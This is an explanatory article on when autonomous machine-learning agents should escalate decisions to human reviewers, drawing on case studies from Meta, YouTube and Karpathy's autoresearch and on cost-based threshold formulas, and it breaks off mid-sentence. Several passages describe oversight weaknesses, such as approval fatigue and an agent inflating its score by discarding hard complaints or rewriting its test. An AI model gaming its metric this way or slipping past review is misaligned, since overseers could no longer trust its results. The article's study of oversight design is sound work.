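# When autonomous machine-learning agents should hand decisions back to people

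## Automated model development and the points where people decide

Machine learning (ML) means building software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input, such as the text of an email, and returns a prediction, such as whether the email is spam. Much of the work of building models is repetitive, and engineers have been automating it for more than a decade. The newest software for this is the ML agent, a language-model system that plans and carries out ML work by writing code, running it and acting on the results.

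An ML agent makes many small choices during a job, most of which don't need a person's attention. An escalation occurs when the agent passes a decision, question or blocked task to a person, called the reviewer, instead of settling it alone. An escalation policy is the set of rules for when the agent acts, when it asks and what happens while it waits.

### The development cycle

A hypothetical company receives 200,000 customer complaints a year, about 550 a day, and wants its staff to read the urgent ones first. An ML agent maintains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to mark each complaint as urgent or not urgent. The agent has 4,000 labelled examples, equal to 2 per cent of a year's complaints. A member of staff read each of these complaints and recorded the correct answer, urgent or not urgent, as its label.

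Developing a machine-learning model is a cycle. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, lists eight steps that begin once someone has defined the model's purpose and success criteria: extract, analyse and prepare the data, then train, evaluate, validate, serve and monitor the model. People can do each step by hand, or a program can run the whole sequence.

The first decision is the objective, which the word "urgent" alone does not specify. The classifier will make two kinds of mistake, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls false negatives (here, urgent complaints marked as not urgent) and false positives (non-urgent complaints marked as urgent). A typical classifier produces a number between 0 and 1, and anything above a cut-off counts as urgent. According to the glossary, a person chooses this cut-off; it is not set by training. The company has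 to tell the system how much worse it is to miss a report of a gas leak than to read a billing query early.

Next the agent gathers complaints, cleans them and divides the labelled ones, perhaps 3,200 for training, 400 for comparing candidate models and 400 held back as a test set. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels in the training set. Offline evaluation then tests the model on stored data, in this case the test set. This gives only a rough estimate of the share of urgent complaints the model catches. If one complaint in ten is urgent, the test set contains about 40 urgent ones, and each one the model misses lowers the measured catch rate by 2.5 percentage points. Google Cloud also advises comparing the new model with the one already in service and checking separate segments of the data, such as customer regions, because a model can improve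 overall while its accuracy varies widely between them.

A model that passes offline tests on stored complaints may still do poorly on new ones. Online evaluation tests it on live users or traffic. The company might send a small share of incoming complaints to the new model (a canary deployment) or split the traffic between the old and new models and compare results (an A/B test). If the new model performs well, the company deploys it for everyone and monitors it. A fall in accuracy, a new batch of labels, a scheduled date or a shift in what customers write about can each trigger retraining, which starts the process again.

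Even without an agent, this pipeline contains an escalation rule. Google Cloud recommends stopping the pipeline so that the data science team can investigate when incoming data no longer has the expected structure, for instance because a field is missing. If only the data's statistical patterns have changed, it recommends retraining the model. Someone foresaw both cases and wrote a rule for each, but an agent meets cases that nobody foresaw.

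### From searching settings to editing code

In earlier automated machine learning, or AutoML, an engineer listed the kinds of model the software could try and the hyperparameters it could vary (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large a step each training update takes), and the software searched the combinations for the best score. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, observe that drawing up that list often takes considerable expertise. The list also limits what the software can try. *RecHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for recommendation systems, gives examples of changes outside any such list, including redesigning the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. An agent built on a language model can make those changes because, as *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) puts it, it "can modify arbitrary code".

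This changes where people make decisions. Under AutoML, the engineer who listed the options had in effect approved all of them before the search began. An agent that can edit the code can make choices nobody has approved in advance, such as how to split the complaints, which ones to discard as noise and which score to report.

The extra freedom does not automatically produce better models. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit all of a model's code for 50 rounds on each of four datasets. This cost $20 to $50 per dataset, and the results were 0.1 per cent behind conventional tuning. They then had the agent write alternative components once per model, for about $10, and used a conventional search to choose among them. This method finished 1.3 per cent ahead. They think the agent did worse alone because it settled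 on a narrow set of techniques and tested one edit at a time. Four datasets are weak evidence for the size of either gap, but the second method also gained 0.6 per cent on average across the full set of 45.

The evidence is more favourable to agents on choosing what to try. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents ran over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The model's architecture, or overall design, accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in results, and tuning within a design accounted for 6 per cent. However, the agents picked from a structured menu of 108,000 combinations, so the finding is stronger evidence about which choices matter than about the value of unrestricted editing.

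### Draft, debug, improve

Most agents of this type share a simple loop. Jiang and colleagues treat model building as a search for the script with the best score:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible scripts and $h(s)$ is the score of script $s$, such as its accuracy on validation data. AIDE keeps every script it has tried in a tree and chooses its next step by a fixed rule. It drafts new scripts until it has enough first attempts. After that, if a script has crashed and the agent has not reached its limit on repairs, it debugs that script. Otherwise it improves the best working script by exactly one change, so that any difference in the score has a single cause.

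For the complaint classifier, the first draft might count the words in each complaint and fit a simple model to the counts. The run crashes because some complaints are empty, so the agent reads the error log and adds a line to skip them. The second run works. The agent then replaces the word counts with a language model's representation of the text, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats the cycle. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three phases of drafting, debugging and improving, and chooses the next phase based on the outcome of the last run. *ML-Master* (2025) adds a limit, so that the agent abandons a branch after too many debugging attempts in a row.

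The debugging often succeeds. Over Li's 27 days the system attempted 64 automatic repairs, and 52 worked the first time.

AIDE's published algorithm has no step that hands a decision to a person. When repairs to a script fail, the agent drops it and works on another. That makes sense when the code is faulty, but it doesn't help when the agent has been locked out of the complaints database. The scoring function $h$ also comes from outside the loop, so the agent can keep improving its score even if $h$ doesn't match what the complaints team means by "urgent". Further experiments won't reveal the mismatch.

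### What the person supplies

Escalations differ in what the agent needs from a person. *Human Tool* (2026), a proposal for letting language models call on people much as they call software tools, describes each person by capabilities, information and authority. For model development, it helps to split capabilities in two, because labelling a thousand complaints and restoring a database connection are very different tasks. This gives four kinds of escalation, all of which arise for the complaint agent.

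| Kind | What the person supplies | A decision the complaint agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A fact, definition or preference missing from the instructions | Does a threat to close an account count as urgent? |
| Labels | Correct answers for examples | Should staff label another 1,000 complaints before the next retraining? |
| Permission | Authority for an action the agent could already carry out | May the retrained classifier replace the one in service? |
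| Repair | A fix beyond the agent's own means | The database rejects the agent's password. Should it keep trying, use last week's copy or hand over? |

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) sets out a response to each kind of gap. If a required value is missing, the agent asks only for that value. If the action would create a binding commitment or a high-impact change, the agent pauses, states the consequences and requests explicit approval. If the agent cannot tell whether its last step worked, it runs a check and, if the result is inconclusive, hands the task over, which is a repair in the table's terms.

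Usage data shows roughly how often each kind arises. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent stopped, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and clarifying a vague request in 13 per cent. Together, these requests for information made up nearly half of the stops. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12 per cent and approval before an action for 11 per cent. Labels do not appear among the reasons, which is unsurprising because people use the product mostly for software engineering. Claude itself classified the reasons, so the shares are approximate.

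The kinds are easy to confuse in practice, and the harmful confusion is between information and permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a control layer for customer-service agents that separates the two. A customer who answers a question about why they want to cancel has not yet authorised the cancellation. Authorisation requires a separate confirmation that shows the exact action, covers one execution and lapses if the action changes. By the same logic, a manager who tells the complaint agent that threats to close an account are urgent has not approved the model the agent then trains on that definition.

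Better agents will probably need fewer repairs, and perhaps fewer labels, but they won't necessarily need permission less often. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that as agents improve, the question shifts from what they can do to what an organisation can responsibly delegate, because software goals contain priorities and trade-offs that someone has to answer for. It proposes that agents send formal "Consultation Request Packs" when they need human expertise, and that people reply with recorded, auditable resolutions.

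### In the loop and on the loop

A human-in-the-loop system pauses until a person responds, while a human-on-the-loop system keeps working under the watch of a person who can redirect or stop it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. Their test is whether the decision would still take effect if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. A system that acts only after a human approves therefore has a gate, while one that acts unless a human objects within a limited time has a switch, although the two can look nearly identical on a screen.

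The test applies to one decision at a time, so the same manager can hold both positions. If the complaint classifier cannot go live without her signature, she is in the loop for deployment. If she then watches a dashboard and can restore the old model, she is on the loop for the classifier's daily operation. Baum and Laux add a third position, in which a person sets limits before the system runs, such as a monthly cap on the agent's computing budget, and revises them later.

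*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the person prevents harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises an action; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data. A policy's promise of a human in the loop may therefore refer to any of these roles.

Human checkpoints are still the norm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68 per cent of 86 deployed systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Nearly all interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) called human-in-the-loop the current default, and they widely expected a move towards human-on-the-loop as confidence grows. One exception came from defence, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions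 whatever the technology can do.

Experienced Claude Code users already rely less on step-by-step approval than new users do, and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without step-by-step approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that the figure passed 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones.

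### Asking too much and asking too little

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that made it useful, while one that always continues without asking risks misreading what the user wanted. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, penalises both. If the complaint agent guesses that threats to close an account are routine, it can misfile thousands of complaints before anyone notices. If it asks about every ambiguous phrase, it saves the complaints team little or no work.

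An agent that asks for approval too often wastes people's time and can also weaken their oversight. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face a stream of prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Errors can then go unexamined despite the approvals, just as they would if the agent never asked.

How much review a system needs is also hard to guess from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a 76 per cent reliability target, one needed human review on 39.2 per cent of tasks and the other on 29.6 per cent.

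The reviewer may also have to answer other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with a separate penalty for each search an agent makes, each interruption, each answer and each period a task remains unfinished. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how the agents' questions delayed one another had an average total penalty 18 to 31 per cent lower than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every human answer is correct, so it overstates the value of asking. In the model, an agent that still has other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent carries on.

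## Which decisions to leave to the agent

An escalation policy has to assign every decision in a project to the agent or a person. The choice depends mostly on whether a program can measure how well the decision turned out, whether a mistake can be reversed, and who has the knowledge or authority to decide.

The choice of model architecture is easy to leave to the complaint agent. Testing on the validation complaints shows within hours whether a new design is better, the agent can restore the old code if it isn't, and nobody on the complaints team has a preference. A reviewer would mostly add delay. For most other decisions in the project, the answer to at least one of the questions is less favorable.

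| Decision | Can a program measure success? | Is a mistake reversible? | Who has the knowledge or authority? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which architecture to train | Yes, on validation complaints | Yes | The agent | The agent |
| Which complaints to discard as noise | Not safely, because discarding hard ones also raises the score | Yes, if the originals remain | Staff who read complaints | The agent proposes and staff check a sample |
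| How many billing queries are worth reading to catch one gas leak | No | The setting is, but a missed leak isn't | The company | A person |
| Whether to delete old complaints to free storage | Only the space saved | No | Whoever answers for the records | A person |
| Whether to replace the classifier in service | Yes, after days of live traffic | The model is, but its missed complaints aren't | The complaints manager | A person |

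An agent can reverse only the mistakes it notices, so a change that is easy to undo may stay in place for weeks if nothing measures its effect. Decisions that alter the measure itself need particular care. If the agent throws out the complaints it finds hardest to classify, its score goes up, and nobody could tell from the score that anything had gone wrong. The agent can undo an experiment's code but cannot recover the computing time the experiment used, so a person should set the computing budget beforehand.

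### Settling the questions in advance

Autoresearch, a small ML agent released in 2026 by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, has a job narrow enough that the answers to all three questions are favourable. According to Fortune (2026), it has one file it can modify, one objectively testable metric and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Karpathy's instructions, in a text file named program.md, let the agent change only the training script and forbid it to touch the script that handles data and evaluation, according to Verdent, an AI coding company. The agent is therefore not allowed to raise its score by rewriting the test, although an instruction is weaker protection than a locked file.

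The instructions tell the agent "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue" once the experiments have begun, because the person might be asleep. Fortune's account also mentions a stopping criterion, but the passage Verdent quotes tells the agent never to stop. The ban takes effect only "after the initial setup", and it forbids asking whether to continue, a question whose answer would nearly always be yes for a private experiment with a fixed metric.

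Karpathy also wrote down his preference for simple code. A tiny improvement isn't worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, and a change that deletes code without losing performance is always worth keeping. The agent still has to judge what counts as ugly, but it doesn't have to guess whether its owner cares about simplicity.

### A review at every stage

Production models are harder to isolate because they serve several goals at once and other teams depend on them. Meta has built two ML agents for such models and gave its engineers very different roles in each.

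*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves the models Meta uses to rank adverts. Each session starts with a model, an objective and a computing limit. The agent proposes ideas, and an engineer approves one or substitutes another. The agent then plans a set of experiments, and the engineer confirms the plan and the computing it needs. Next, the agent writes the code, trains the models and analyses the results. The engineer checks this work before the agent drafts a proposal, then revises the proposal and sends it through Meta's standard review. At the end of each stage, the engineer can also ask for changes or end the session.

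The engineer's reviews are meant to limit the damage from any single bad decision. Gao and colleagues give the example of catching a hallucinated code change before training starts. The example doesn't quite fit the reviews they list, because the agent writes the code and launches the training within one stage, with no engineer in between. They credit automated pre-flight checks with catching calls to functions that don't exist. Anyone copying the design could reasonably leave such errors to a program and have the engineer focus on the choice of idea and the strength of the evidence.

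Some of the evidence checks can become rules too. The agent sometimes promoted a candidate based on one training run even though the results varied enough to justify another. Triggering a re-run automatically whenever the variation passed a threshold made this much less common.

In a test of basic competence, Gao and colleagues asked single-step questions about one model's training settings, evaluation and infrastructure. The agent with Meta's domain knowledge answered 68 per cent correctly, compared with 16 per cent for an ML agent with general tools and 8 per cent for a plain language model. A company can evidently supply much of the missing knowledge by writing it down. But the best configuration still got about a third of the questions wrong, which is a fair argument for having people review its work.

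The cost of those reviewers is unclear. Gao and colleagues report "multiple times" as many completed iterations per engineer-week as under manual work, but give no absolute figures. They are just as vague about the gains in training success and in reviewers' acceptance of proposals. They quantify only offline improvements, reporting reductions of 0.44 to 2.56 per cent in prediction error on one experimental model.

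### A month of experiments without a pause

The other system, MLE agents 2.0, never waits for an engineer during its search. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) apply it to the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar, before they type. In each round, the system looks for ideas, selects about seven changes, writes the code for each and trains the resulting models in parallel. It keeps those that pass a fixed test.

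Engineers keep control of the objective, the search direction, the final review and the online test. They steer the agent by editing material it already reads, such as lists of ideas to try and directions that have failed. Their edits take effect in the next round, without interrupting the current one.

The agent tries to minimise this objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.3 \times \text{click NE} + 0.7 \times \text{downstream NE}$$

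Normalised entropy (NE) is a model's prediction error divided by the error from always predicting the average rate, so lower is better. The click term covers whether people choose a suggestion, and the downstream term covers what they do afterwards. The engineers gave the downstream term more weight because it had tracked live results more closely in earlier experiments.

A candidate must improve the objective by at least 0.0005 over a variance probe, a run in the same round that measures how much training noise moves the score. Suppose a change lowers downstream NE by 0.0020 but raises click NE by 0.0010. The objective falls by 0.7 × 0.0020 − 0.3 × 0.0010 = 0.0011, so the agent keeps the change even though click prediction got worse. The engineers settled that trade-off when they chose the weights, so the agent can apply them hundreds of times without asking.

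Over 31 days the agent tested 1,097 candidates and accepted 325. It used about 360,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or roughly 1,100 per accepted change. If each candidate had needed an engineer's approval, a request would have arrived about every 41 minutes, day and night.

The objective fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388. Li and colleagues treat the 325 acceptances as search decisions, not as proven improvements, because a few runs will pass any such margin by luck. The online test is better evidence. Over more than a week, people who received the agent's model searched 0.23 per cent more than people who received the existing one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.38 per cent), which is a small gain but probably a real one.

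### Where the engineers had to step in

The first objective was wrong. MLE agents 1.0, the earlier version, maximised a standard measure of click prediction that gave too much weight to people heading straight for a particular result, whose clicks are very easy to predict. Improvements in offline tests did not reliably carry over to live users. Engineers diagnosed the problem and replaced the measure, which the agent could not do from inside its own loop.

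Version 1.0 also made eight unsuccessful attempts in a row to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, before an engineer redirected it to the architecture. It ran one experiment at a time, and early experiments took 6 to 10 hours, so the streak probably took two or three days. The streak alone is weaker evidence of a dead end than it may seem, because the agent's acceptance rate on the search-bar model was 10 in 64, or 15.6 per cent, and at that rate eight independent experiments would all fail about a quarter of the time. An engineer can use knowledge of the model, as well as the number of failures, to decide whether to change direction.

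Version 2.0 records failed directions, which makes such streaks less likely but doesn't prevent them. It also corrects only some of its old mistakes. It removed one harmful change after 18 later experiments had shown the damage, but the final model still contained steps that had worsened the objective.

The campaign also went on too long. The agent found its best model well before the end, and later rounds added nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that more computing doesn't help once a search space is exhausted, and that progress then depends on new ideas or new models to work on.

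Two further problems appeared only with live users. Some offline improvements don't hold up online, and the agent can only use the objective the engineers gave it to predict which ones will. The final model also made the search page slower to appear. Speed was not in the objective, so the agent had no reason to protect it or mention the delay. The engineers knew about the delay because their online test tracked display time as a guardrail, a metric that a launch should not worsen.

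The acceptance rate rose from 15.6 per cent in version 1.0 to 29.6 per cent in version 2.0, but this does not prove that the agent improved. The objective and the search budget both changed between versions, and an easier test would raise the acceptance rate just as better ideas would.

Both Meta teams nevertheless say that the design of the loop around the language model matters a great deal, and Gao and colleagues say it matters more than the model's reasoning ability. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found otherwise on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competition tasks. Given the same language model, hardware and 24-hour limit, one long session of a plain coding agent matched or beat four elaborate open-source systems on every frontier model they tried. Giving the agent direct access to files and a place to run code made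 by far the largest difference.

The two findings can be reconciled because a benchmark comes with a defined objective and separate test data, which are the parts Meta's engineers had to repair or protect. Brilliantov and colleagues give good reason to let a strong agent organise its own search, but their result is not evidence about whether the agent should choose what to search for.

### An agent that runs its own live tests

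YouTube has delegated more than either Meta team. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a pair of agents that improve its video recommendations and decide for themselves which new models to try on viewers. They write the problem as one optimisation inside another:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D}; \theta, \Phi)$$

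$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C$$

The first line is ordinary training, which finds the model weights $\theta$ with the lowest proxy loss, given the logged data $\mathcal{D}$ and a configuration $\Phi$. The proxy loss is an error score that stands in for what YouTube wants. The second line chooses the configuration (the optimizer, architecture and reward) whose trained model does best on the live metrics $\mathcal{M}$ while keeping system costs $\mathcal{G}$, such as the cost of training, within a limit $C$.

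One agent runs every five minutes to propose configurations, start training jobs or score results offline. The other runs once a day to rank the candidates, assign live traffic to the best and end tests that no longer look promising. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. The agents' instructions list the live metrics in order of importance and set guardrails, such as a 1 per cent limit on the rise in a particular metric.

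The agents may even rewrite the reward, the rule that defines what the recommendation model learns to predict. In one case they added a signal for whether a viewer was actively engaging with content, which in the live test raised the main metric for the video page by 0.17 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.22) and the site-wide metric by 0.05 per cent (0.02 to 0.08). Meta's engineers kept the equivalent decision for themselves, but the difference in authority is smaller than it seems, because the agents had no permission to change $\mathcal{M}$. The reward is part of the proxy in the first line, and tests on live traffic can show whether a new one serves $\mathcal{M}$.

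On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 per cent of the previous six months' manual launches on the site-wide metric and 73 per cent on the metric for the page. But refining one architecture raised the page's metric by 0.12 per cent with no detectable change across YouTube as a whole. Engineers still have to decide whether gains like this are worth launching, because a ranked list of metrics isn't enough on its own.

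| Decision | Autoresearch | A-MLE | MLE agents 2.0 | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Person | Person | Engineers | People set the live metrics, and agents may change the training reward |
| What to try next | Agent | Agent proposes, engineer approves | Agent, with engineers steering | Agents, from an engineer's initial idea |
| Whether an experiment succeeded | Agent, by a fixed metric | Agent analyses, engineer confirms | Agent, by a fixed margin | Agents |
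| Whether to test on live users | Does not arise | Meta's standard review | Engineers | Agents |
| Whether to launch | Does not arise | Meta's standard review | Engineers | Engineers |

YouTube's arrangement suits a product where a failed test does little harm. Ending the test restores the old recommendations, and viewers will only have seen slightly worse videos for a few days. The complaint company cannot undo a missed gas leak by restoring last week's classifier, so it has good reason to have people decide when to start live tests.

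### How much work an agent can finish alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

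The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

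An agent can run far beyond its time horizon when its work consists of short tasks and someone has defined a score for each. MLE agents 2.0 ran for 31 days without needing a time horizon of a month because it completed a long series of such tasks, and each failure lost a few hours of training.

Many research decisions have no such score, and models did worse on these in METR's tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters more here because designing an evaluation resembles what Meta's engineers did when they replaced the click measure.

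Ordinary research work is also harder for agents than the time horizons suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at an 80 per cent success rate, are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

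Those ratios are rough because they depend on the extrapolation, but a large gap is believable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in its earlier suite as self-contained and well specified, with clear success criteria. Work inside a company often depends on information that isn't in the instructions. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing information rather than a lack of skill, in which case having the agent ask a question at the right time would help more than using a better model.

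### Ability and authority

A useful way to classify the limits is by what would remove them. A more capable agent should repeat failing ideas less often, revisit its past decisions more reliably and notice when a search has stopped producing improvements. None of this requires anyone's permission, and some of it may not even require a better model. Left to themselves, YouTube's agents drifted into trivial adjustments, such as changing a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11, but an instruction to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation countered this tendency.

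Agents' difficulty in diagnosing a bad objective also looks like a gap in ability, though one that is harder to close. Whether click prediction tracks live results is a factual question that an agent could investigate using records of past online tests. YouTube's agents already do some of this when they redesign the reward, but METR's failed evaluation designs suggest that people should keep checking the objective for now. Better prediction will narrow the gap between offline and online results but won't eliminate it, because neither engineers nor agents can be certain how users will respond to a model until users see it.

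The slower search page combines both kinds of limit. An agent could easily measure display time and report that it had worsened. Even a more capable agent would not know how much delay Meta should accept for 0.23 per cent more searches, because that depends on what Meta wants. Choosing search volume as a goal also takes judgement, because people may search more when the suggestions are useful or when they need more attempts to find what they want. The other engagement measures in Meta's test gave some support to the first explanation, but someone still had to decide that more searching was worth pursuing.

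According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff still choose what to research and which ideas and findings deserve more work. They also make the decisions to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Agents may take over judging ideas as their judgement improves. But the company must answer for the consequences of scaling, pausing or deploying systems, so someone would still need to authorise those decisions even if an agent could predict the consequences perfectly. A company can delegate that authority within limits, as YouTube did for live tests, but people must decide whether to delegate it.

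## Setting an escalation threshold from costs

Even among the choices a company lets its agent make, the agent is more likely to be wrong in some cases than in others. It escalates a case to a person when the estimated probability that it is right falls below the escalation threshold. Where to set the threshold depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of a reviewer's time.

Suppose the company reorganises its complaints database, and the new version has several undocumented date columns. The complaint agent trains on older complaints and tests on newer ones, so it has to pick the column that records when each complaint arrived. If it picks wrongly, the training run is worthless, and repeating it costs $300. An engineer could identify the right column in half an hour, which costs the company $30.

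### Weighing a mistake against a reviewer's time

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's choice is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong action and $c_\ell$ the cost of the reviewer's time. Acting costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average, while asking a reviewer who is always right costs $c_\ell$. The agent should therefore escalate when

$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

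If a mistake costs $c_w$ = $300 and a review costs $c_\ell$ = $30, the threshold is 0.90. An agent that is 88 per cent likely to be right should ask, because acting would cost $36 on average and asking costs $30. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other, provided the agent's probabilities are accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.75 if a mistake costs four times as much as a review, and 0.98 if a mistake costs fifty times as much.

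Reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is right with probability $q$, escalating costs $c_\ell + (1-q)c_w$, and the threshold becomes

$$q - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If the engineer is right 95 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 0.85. The agent at 0.88 should now act, because acting has an expected cost of $36, while asking would cost $45, made up of $30 for the engineer's time and $15 for the 5 per cent chance of losing $300 anyway. A company that assumes its reviewers are perfect instead of measuring $q$ will pay for some reviews that cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

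The cost of asking also includes the delay. If computers reserved for the training run sit idle overnight at a cost of $40, an escalation costs $70, and the threshold with a perfect reviewer falls to 0.77. If the agent has other work to do in the meantime, the threshold stays near 0.90.

The formula stops being useful when mistakes are very expensive. If deleting records the company must keep would cost it $100,000, the threshold is 0.9997. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent errs less than 3 times in 10,000, the company would need about 10,000 correct decisions in a row. A flat rule that a person makes such decisions avoids relying on a probability that is so hard to verify. An agent that needs permission to act also still needs it when it is very likely to be right.

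### Checking before asking

If the agent's chosen date column has a 0.80 probability of being right, going ahead without help costs $60 on average, and asking a perfect reviewer costs $30. The agent can also compare the column with the timestamps on a sample of the original complaint emails, which costs $5 and shows for certain whether the choice is right. It then asks the engineer only if the choice is wrong, so the expected cost is $5 + 0.20 × $30 = $11.

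Having this test changes the policy for nearly every case. The agent should run the test when the probability is between about 0.17 and 0.98, act without testing when it is higher, and go straight to the engineer when it is lower. Without the test, the agent would have taken every case below 0.90 to the engineer.

A weaker check can be useless. Suppose it catches only half of wrong choices and never flags a right one. A pass then raises the probability that the agent's choice is right from 0.80 to 0.89, still below the threshold of 0.90, so the agent would ask the engineer whatever the result. The agent should run a check only if at least one possible result would change what it does next.

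### When to stop working and ask

A long job gives the agent many chances to ask for help, and each further step has a cost but may also reveal how well the work is going. Choosing when to stop is called an optimal stopping problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies this idea to a small language model that can hand a half-finished answer to a stronger one. The stronger model takes the place of the human reviewer, and the costs have the same form. Escalating costs $\gamma$, a wrong answer costs $L$, and the stronger model is right with probability $q$. At the last step, the small model should escalate if its chance of success is no higher than $q - \gamma/L$, which is the threshold above in different notation.

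At earlier steps the model can also wait:

$$V_t(b) = \min\left\{\gamma + (1-q)L,\;\; \kappa + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) \mid B_t = b\right]\right\}$$

Here $V_t(b)$ is the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards when the estimated chance of success, $B_t$, equals $b$, and $\kappa$ is the cost of one more step. The first term is the cost of escalating now, and the second is the cost of taking another step and then making the best choice available. Solving the equation backwards from the last step gives a threshold for every step.

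Waiting has value even though new evidence is as likely, on average, to be bad news as good. The evidence may move the estimate far enough to settle whether to escalate, and the model can still escalate afterwards. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model is right 60 per cent of the time and the stronger one 90 per cent. The cost is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for an escalation and 0.002 for each of 40 steps. The threshold is 0.75 at the last step but only 0.02 to 0.08 before that, because the cost of another step is so small.

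A simpler rule, which compares escalating now with finishing the job alone, was less accurate than the optimal schedule and cost more. It got 93.4 per cent of answers right at a computing cost of 0.129 per case, compared with 96.0 per cent at 0.111. Its threshold starts at 0.83, but every case starts with an estimate of 0.60, so it escalates 62 per cent of cases after a single piece of evidence. A constant threshold tuned on the simulation got 95.8 per cent right at the same cost as the optimal schedule. Most of the benefit came from waiting for evidence, which a company can do without solving the equation.

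Shaikh's test on real models used only a constant threshold. On 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62 per cent and the larger one 81 per cent. Handing over from the small model to the larger one partway through solved about 75 per cent, while generating roughly as much text as the small model did alone. Waiting for the small model to finish before deciding generated 1.41 times as much. Handing over still costs more than using the small model alone, because some of the text comes from the larger model, which costs more to run.

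The same test shows a problem with treating $q$ as a constant. Shaikh's figures imply that the larger model solved 154 of the 160 tasks the smaller one solved, but only 54 of the 97 the smaller one failed. Human reviewers may well also be less accurate on questions the agent finds hard. If the engineer is right 95 per cent of the time overall but 80 per cent of the time on those questions, the threshold for them is 0.70.

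### From the reject option to learning to defer

The cost rule is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input, a choice now called the reject option. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it for a cost that varies by case. The system rejects input $x$ when

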